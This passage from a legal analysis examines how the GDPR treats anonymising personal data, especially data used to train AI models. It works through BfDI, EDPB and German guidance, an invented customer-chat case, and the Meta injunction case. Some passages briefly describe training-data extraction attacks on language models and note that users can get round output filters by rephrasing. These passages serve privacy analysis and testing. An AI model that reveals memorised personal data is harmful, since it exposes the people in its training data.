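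The critics are right, however, that the provider could make the table for its own planning and decide a year later to sell it to the insurer, because the GDPR no longer applies once the data are anonymous. The test covers only plans the provider already has when it anonymises the data. If the provider hides those plans, it has no valid assessment to show, but the authority would have to prove what the provider intended at the time.

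### Anonymising instead of erasing

Under Article 17, a company must erase personal data when, for instance, it no longer needs them, or when a customer withdraws consent and there is no other basis for keeping them. Article 6(1)(c) allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal duty. The BfDI concluded that a company can anonymise the data instead of erasing them and use the duty to erase as its legal basis.

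The BfDI started from the principle of storage limitation in Article 5(1)(e), under which a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs to. A company can comply by erasing the data or by anonymising them, since both end the identifiable form. The BfDI applied the same reasoning to the right to erasure in Article 17. It acknowledged that anonymous data carry some risk of re-identification, but argued that erasure does not always destroy data for good either, since Article 4(2) lists "erasure or destruction" as alternatives. It also cited a decision of 5 December 2018 in which the Austrian data protection authority accepted anonymisation as erasure after a person had requested that their data be erased.

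The BfDI's one condition was that the company must have collected the data lawfully. Otherwise a company could collect data illegally and keep its useful content by anonymising it.

Boehm and colleagues disagreed that anonymising data amounts to erasing them. Erasing is meant to make data unreadable, they wrote, whereas anonymising changes them but leaves them readable. They added that the right to erasure belongs to the person concerned, while anonymising mostly serves the company. Their best example is someone who takes part in a study, comes to object to that kind of research on moral grounds and withdraws consent. If the researchers then anonymise the person's data and keep using them, they comply with the BfDI's reading but defeat the reason for the withdrawal.

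That objection is strong where people ask for erasure because they do not want to support a project, but weaker where a company no longer needs old records that nobody has asked about. vzbv accepted that the wording of the GDPR in principle allows anonymisation to count as erasure, but wanted particularly high standards where it replaces erasure. German official guidance still treats the two as alternatives under the principle of storage limitation. *Handreichung Anonymisierung* (2025), from the IT-Planungsrat, the council that coordinates federal and Länder IT policy, states that companies and authorities must erase or anonymise data once they no longer need to identify people.

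This route does not help a company that wants to keep the original data. A shop that makes an anonymous copy of its customer database and keeps using the original has erased nothing. The EDPB notes that such anonymising does not contribute to storage limitation. Its draft offers no guidance on laws that require erasure, so it does not settle whether the BfDI is right to equate anonymisation with erasure.

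### Traffic and location data

Telecommunications companies have to consider their special rules first. In 2020, the BfDI discussed sections 96 and 98 of the Telecommunications Act. Section 9 (traffic data) and section 13 (location data) of a separate act, called the TDDDG since May 2024, replaced them in December 2021.

For additional services, section 13 keeps the choice between anonymising location data and obtaining consent. The operator must therefore be allowed to anonymise the data, or the first option would be pointless. But the operator may do so only to the extent, and for as long as, the service requires.

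For traffic data, the operator's legal basis depends on treating anonymisation as erasure. The ePrivacy Directive requires operators to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need the data to transmit a communication, whereas the German provision mentions only erasure. The two texts agree if anonymising counts as erasing.

Plattform Industrie 4.0 also argued that no legal basis can be necessary, because the directive requires operators to erase or anonymise data without naming one. But a law that requires a company to do this already provides the basis, namely a legal duty under Article 6(1)(c).

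The duty begins, however, only when the operator no longer needs the data for the connection or for another use that the law permits, such as billing. Because the special rules take precedence, an operator that wants to analyse traffic data earlier cannot simply rely on its legitimate interests. A company that converts network signals into statistics in real time, as Telekom described, would presumably have to show that it anonymises each signal when the company would otherwise be legally required to erase it.

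### Health data and other special categories

If anonymising is processing, a hospital needs both a legal basis and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) before it can anonymise its patient records. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Leffer and Leicht note that the exceptions are narrow and that anonymising is often difficult to fit into them. Oddly, the hospital can then keep using identifiable records under the health-care exception but may struggle to justify making them anonymous.

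Most legal writers think lawmakers cannot have intended this, according to Leffer and Leicht, but they disagree on how to avoid it. Some rely on the duty to erase, as the BfDI did. This has some logic, because erasing health data is also processing, and Article 9 can hardly forbid what Article 17 requires. But it helps only when the hospital has to erase the records. Others apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), directly or by analogy. This would cover more cases, but Article 6(4) only requires considering whether special categories are involved, and does not state that a compatible purpose lifts the prohibition in Article 9.

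The EDPB's draft adopts neither solution. It says an exception under Article 9(2) should apply whenever a dataset contains special categories, and presumes that the earlier exception carries over on the same terms as the legal basis. A hospital that anonymises treatment records as part of the treatment process, and for the same purposes, can therefore rely on the exception that covered the treatment. If it anonymises them to produce a dataset for a pharmaceutical company, the presumption does not apply, so it needs the patients' explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law.

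## What does the answer mean for making AI training data?

The GDPR does not apply to training a model on anonymous data, but a company must comply with it while anonymising the data. Leffer and Leicht drew this conclusion in 2022, when they applied the BfDI's 2020 paper to training data. It still holds, but it helps fewer developers than one might have expected in 2020. The BfDI now assumes that developers usually cannot reliably anonymise the huge text collections used to train language models, and a model trained on personal data may contain some of that data.

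Smaller collections can be easier to anonymise, depending on what the model has to learn. Leffer and Leicht doubt that face recognition software can normally learn from anonymous data alone. A model that predicts network faults hardly needs data on whose line failed.

### An invented case: customer-service chats

Suppose a telephone company has stored 200,000 written chats between customers and service staff. It wants to use them to train a model that drafts replies for the staff. The company plans to anonymise copies and keep the originals in case of disputes.

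The company needs a legal basis for anonymising the chats. It stored them to sort out problems with customers' contracts. Under the BfDI's approach, the purpose of anonymising them is to reply more quickly, which is probably close enough to the original purpose to pass the compatibility test. Leffer and Leicht add that effective anonymisation counts in the company's favour, because it greatly reduces the risk to customers. If the company wanted to sell the model to call centres, the link to the original purpose would be weaker.

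Passing the test may not be enough. According to the IT-Planungsrat, most supervisory authorities also require a legal basis, which the BfDI did not in 2020. The company should therefore record why its legitimate interests prevail. It needs this justification anyway for people who appear in the chats but aren't customers, such as a neighbour whose building work cut the cable. It also has to tell its customers about the new purpose.

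The company next replaces names, addresses, birthdays and similar details with placeholders, using "named entity recognition" software to find them. According to the IT-Planungsrat, good models for this are freely available, but some need further training to recognise unusual identifiers. A telephone company would need the software to recognise customer numbers, SIM card numbers and router serial numbers too. If each of 200,000 chats contains three identifiers and the software finds 99 per cent of them, 6,000 identifiers remain in the training data.

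Even software that found every name would miss other details that identify people. A customer might write that he needs a connection by Monday because he is moving into a ground-floor flat opposite the dialysis clinic, and that his wife, who runs the village school, will let the technician in. The software can remove his name and the name of the village, but people who live there will still know who he is. The company could shorten each chat to the technical problem and its solution, which is all the model needs for many replies. It could also generate synthetic chats about the same kinds of problem, but the generator would have to learn from the real chats, so the company would need to check that it does not repeat them.

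As long as the company keeps the original chats, it can search them for a distinctive sentence from a masked chat and find the customer who wrote it. Lightly masked chats are therefore probably still personal data for the company itself. Shortened or synthetic chats are more likely to be anonymous.

The mention of the dialysis clinic is also a problem under Article 9, because it reveals something about the customer's health. The company may have no earlier Article 9 exception that it can extend to the anonymising, since the customer simply typed the sentence into the chat window. The safest course is to leave such chats out of the training data and erase them when they are no longer needed. Connection records that staff have pasted into a chat should be handled the same way, because the stricter rules on traffic data presumably apply to them.

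If the anonymisation fails, the training is also processing of personal data and needs its own legal basis. The project may still be possible, and Leffer and Leicht consider pseudonymisation an especially relevant safeguard for training data. But customers then keep their data protection rights, and the company is responsible for what the model reveals about them. It would be sensible to assess the training from the start as if the data were still personal.

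Better re-identification methods may also defeat anonymisation that once worked. The company can then withdraw the dataset and mask it again, but it cannot do the same with a model already trained on the data.

### Text from the web

The telephone company obtained its chats in the course of its business, but a developer who scrapes the web (uses a program to copy pages in bulk) needs a legal basis even to collect the text. Publishing a person's details online does not make them anonymous. The developer usually has no contract with the people concerned and no practical way to ask for their consent, so legitimate interests are often the only realistic basis.

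The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 list anonymising the data after collection as a safeguard, which can help the developer when it weighs its interests against those of the people in the text. The developer must still justify the copying, which happens before the anonymising. The telephone company might be able to extend an earlier legal basis to the anonymising, but the developer can't do that if the scraping never had one.

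Scale makes anonymising much harder. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, a presentation by BfDI staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) give the example of Meta's Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If masking software missed one identifier per million tokens, 15 million identifiers would remain. They conclude that, in case of doubt, one has to assume the training data still contain personal data.

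### Guidance for public authorities

The IT-Planungsrat's guidance of 28 April 2025 is for public servants who train or commission AI systems. Like the BfDI, it treats anonymising as processing that needs a legal basis, but it cites Hornung and Wagner's article for this and does not list the BfDI's 2020 paper among its sources. The guidance is therefore good evidence that the BfDI's view is widely held in Germany, but not that the 2020 paper is the reason.

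Under the guidance, data minimisation requires anonymous training data where they serve the purpose and the effort is reasonable. The effort is unreasonable if it is out of proportion to the time and money that the AI system will save. An authority may conclude that validation data, which it uses after training to measure how well the system works, need not be anonymous if anonymous data would make the measurement unreliable.

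Because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their tasks, some Länder have passed special laws. Hamburg's expressly allows authorities to anonymise personal data, including special categories, when they develop AI, and it covers the change of purpose. This solves the Article 9 problem more neatly than any interpretation lawyers have proposed, but it does not help a private telephone company.

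### From the data to the model

Leffer and Leicht had already mentioned attacks that reconstruct training data from a model. Some legal writers concluded that a model open to these attacks could itself count as pseudonymised data, and therefore as personal data. This debate was only beginning in 2022.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI (2024), addressed this in a discussion paper that July. It distinguished the language model from the AI system around it, such as a chatbot, and argued that the model stores no personal data because training turns the text into abstract numerical weights. The IT-Planungsrat contrasts this view with an article by Marit Hansen, the commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, and Walczak, who think that language models in many cases do contain personal data from their training.

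In its Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but only if people are very unlikely to extract training data about a person directly from the model or to obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. This applies the Recital 26 test to a model instead of a table.

Whether a model is anonymous can therefore depend on who has access to it. The IT-Planungsrat notes that a developer may be able to derive personal data from a model when its intended users cannot. If the developer publishes the model, everyone's means and background knowledge count. The telephone company's drafting tool would thus be more likely to be anonymous if only a small group of staff could use it than if the company offered the model for download.

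The Opinion also covers models that developers trained unlawfully. If the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach does not by itself make that operation unlawful. This is hard to reconcile with the BfDI's refusal in 2020 to let companies anonymise unlawfully collected data instead of erasing them. Under the Opinion, a developer might keep the useful content of illegally collected data in a model, although an authority can still penalise the original breach.

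The likelihood of extraction depends on memorisation, a model's capacity to reproduce its training data. Bortnikov and Gosten also count passages that a model reproduces only in substance as memorised. They explain that training represents words as lists of numbers and adjusts these numbers step by step, so nobody can open the model and look up a person. But the right prompt can still make the model reproduce the text. They cite an experiment by Nasr and colleagues (2023), who spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text word for word, some with people's contact details. The experiment shows that personal data can be recovered from numerical weights, but not how often ordinary users would come across such data.

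### The 2025 consultation

On 10 July 2025 the BfDI opened a consultation on personal data in AI models. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who had succeeded Kelber as commissioner the year before, said in the announcement that she wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations" with the help of developers and researchers (BfDI, 2025). The BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) originally gave 10 August as the deadline, but the office accepted comments until 31 August.

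The consultation assumed that the GDPR does not apply to training on anonymous data, but that AI models usually have too much training data for full anonymisation to be reliably possible. Leffer and Leicht share the first view. The second means that the developer of a large language model can rarely count on anonymisation to take its data outside the GDPR before training begins. In their account of the consultation, Bortnikov and Gosten rely on Recital 26 and Opinion 28/2024 and do not mention the 2020 paper.

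Full anonymisation might also make a general model much less useful. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), by the German digital-policy association D64, argues that a model needs to know, for instance, that Angela Merkel was chancellor. Without information about people, it would know about events but not who took part in them. This is a fair point about a general chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving customers' names in the telephone company's chats.

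Even if the telephone company anonymised its chats perfectly, its tool could still contain information about strangers. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, distinguishes pretrained models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data, from models fine-tuned afterwards for a particular use. The company would most likely fine-tune somebody else's pretrained model. As D64 points out, fine-tuning without personal data does not remove what the underlying model has memorised.

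The BfDI evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, they divided as follows on whether a language model can be anonymous:

- One sixth said that it never is. One public body listed conditions such as anonymous training data and unsuccessful extraction attacks, and considered them hardly realistic.
- One sixth said that it always is, because a model is only an abstract mathematical object. Bortnikov and Gosten note that this contradicts the EDPB's opinion.
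- Two thirds said that it depends on the risk in the particular case. One association thought the risk could be minimal if only a limited group inside an organisation used the model.

These shares measure respondents' opinions, not how anonymous any model is. The large number of business respondents may also have raised the third answer's share. Bitkom (2025), for instance, praised the consultation for allowing a debate that respects the GDPR's risk-based framework.

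Respondents disagreed just as much about the danger of extraction. Thirty-seven per cent of the answers called it real or high, and 27 per cent called it low. Some of those who considered it low argued that extraction yields only data about public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. D64 reported that Claude Opus 4.1 could say who Specht-Riemenschneider was with web search off. This shows that the model had memorised something about her, but it does not refute the argument, because a federal commissioner is a public figure. The contact details extracted in Nasr and colleagues' experiment are more troubling.

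Developers can try to measure the risk themselves. Respondents suggested attacking the model with prompts designed to bring out personal data, testing whether it behaves as if it had seen a particular record, and estimating how many attempts it takes to reproduce a given passage. But respondents said in 28 per cent of the answers that such tests reveal little about anonymity, and in as many that no test finds every risk.

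The last main subject was how to respond when someone asks to access, correct or erase their data in a model. Here 76 per cent favoured measures at system level, such as filters that block an answer before the user sees it. Bortnikov and Gosten record that respondents said these measures treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present. Removing the person's data from the training set and retraining the model would be more effective, but many considered it too expensive. Respondents said "machine unlearning", which tries to remove information from a finished model, was still experimental.

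D64 compared filters to a leaky fence because users can get round them by rephrasing their questions. It still wanted developers to use them, along with further training that teaches the model to withhold information about a person. It also wanted developers to delete the person's data from the training set and exclude it from future training. These measures would give the customer near the dialysis clinic some protection, but much less than if the company had removed his chat before training.

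### De-identification in the Meta case

A court had already considered an option between anonymising the data and using them unchanged. In May 2025, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Meta relied on its legitimate interests. According to D64, Meta argued in particular that it de-identified selected personal data, which means removing certain details that point directly to a person.

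The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found that removing identifiers such as names and email addresses was one of the measures that reduced the effect on users. Users could also object or make their posts private.

De-identification can therefore help a developer even if it does not make the data anonymous. The GDPR still applied to Meta's posts, so the court had to balance the interests of both sides, and it took de-identification into account in doing so. The telephone company could make the same argument if its masking turned out to be incomplete, although customers who write to a service desk have not published their messages.

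D64 cites the case as evidence that companies such as Meta do not take extraction attacks seriously enough, but does not mention that Meta won. However, the judgment does not settle the matter. A chapter title in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* indicates that these were expedited proceedings, in which the court examined the law and the facts only provisionally.

### The BfDI's guide and the Digital Omnibus

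The BfDI has since published a guide for federal bodies on using AI. heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection* reports that the guide's suggestions for reducing the intrusion into people's rights include pseudonymising training data, removing names, telephone numbers and tax numbers as far as possible, and applying differential privacy. The guide also recommends filters that make it harder to extract personal data from a model. These measures are meant to reduce risk at several stages, which fits the office's premise that anonymisation alone will rarely suffice.

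Specht-Riemenschneider explains in the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (6 May 2026) that the guide draws on the consultation. The report takes no final position on memorised data. It describes the responses as a basis for the commissioner's further thinking and calls on lawmakers to create specific legal bases for AI.

The European Commission had made proposals of this kind in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. One would write into the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation merely because somebody else can identify the person. Another would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. In her report, the commissioner criticised the change to the definition of personal data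 but welcomed the aim of clarifying when AI training is allowed. She wanted the law to treat training for the common good differently from purely commercial training. The proposals were still in the legislative process at the time, and the European data protection authorities were preparing a joint opinion.

The proposal most useful to the telephone company concerns special categories of data that remain in a training set by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to prevent the model from using it in its answers or disclosing it to others. The proposal would give the company an exception under Article 9 for a health detail its software had missed, such as the sentence about the dialysis clinic, but the company would still have to delete that sentence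 once it found it, unless that took disproportionate effort.
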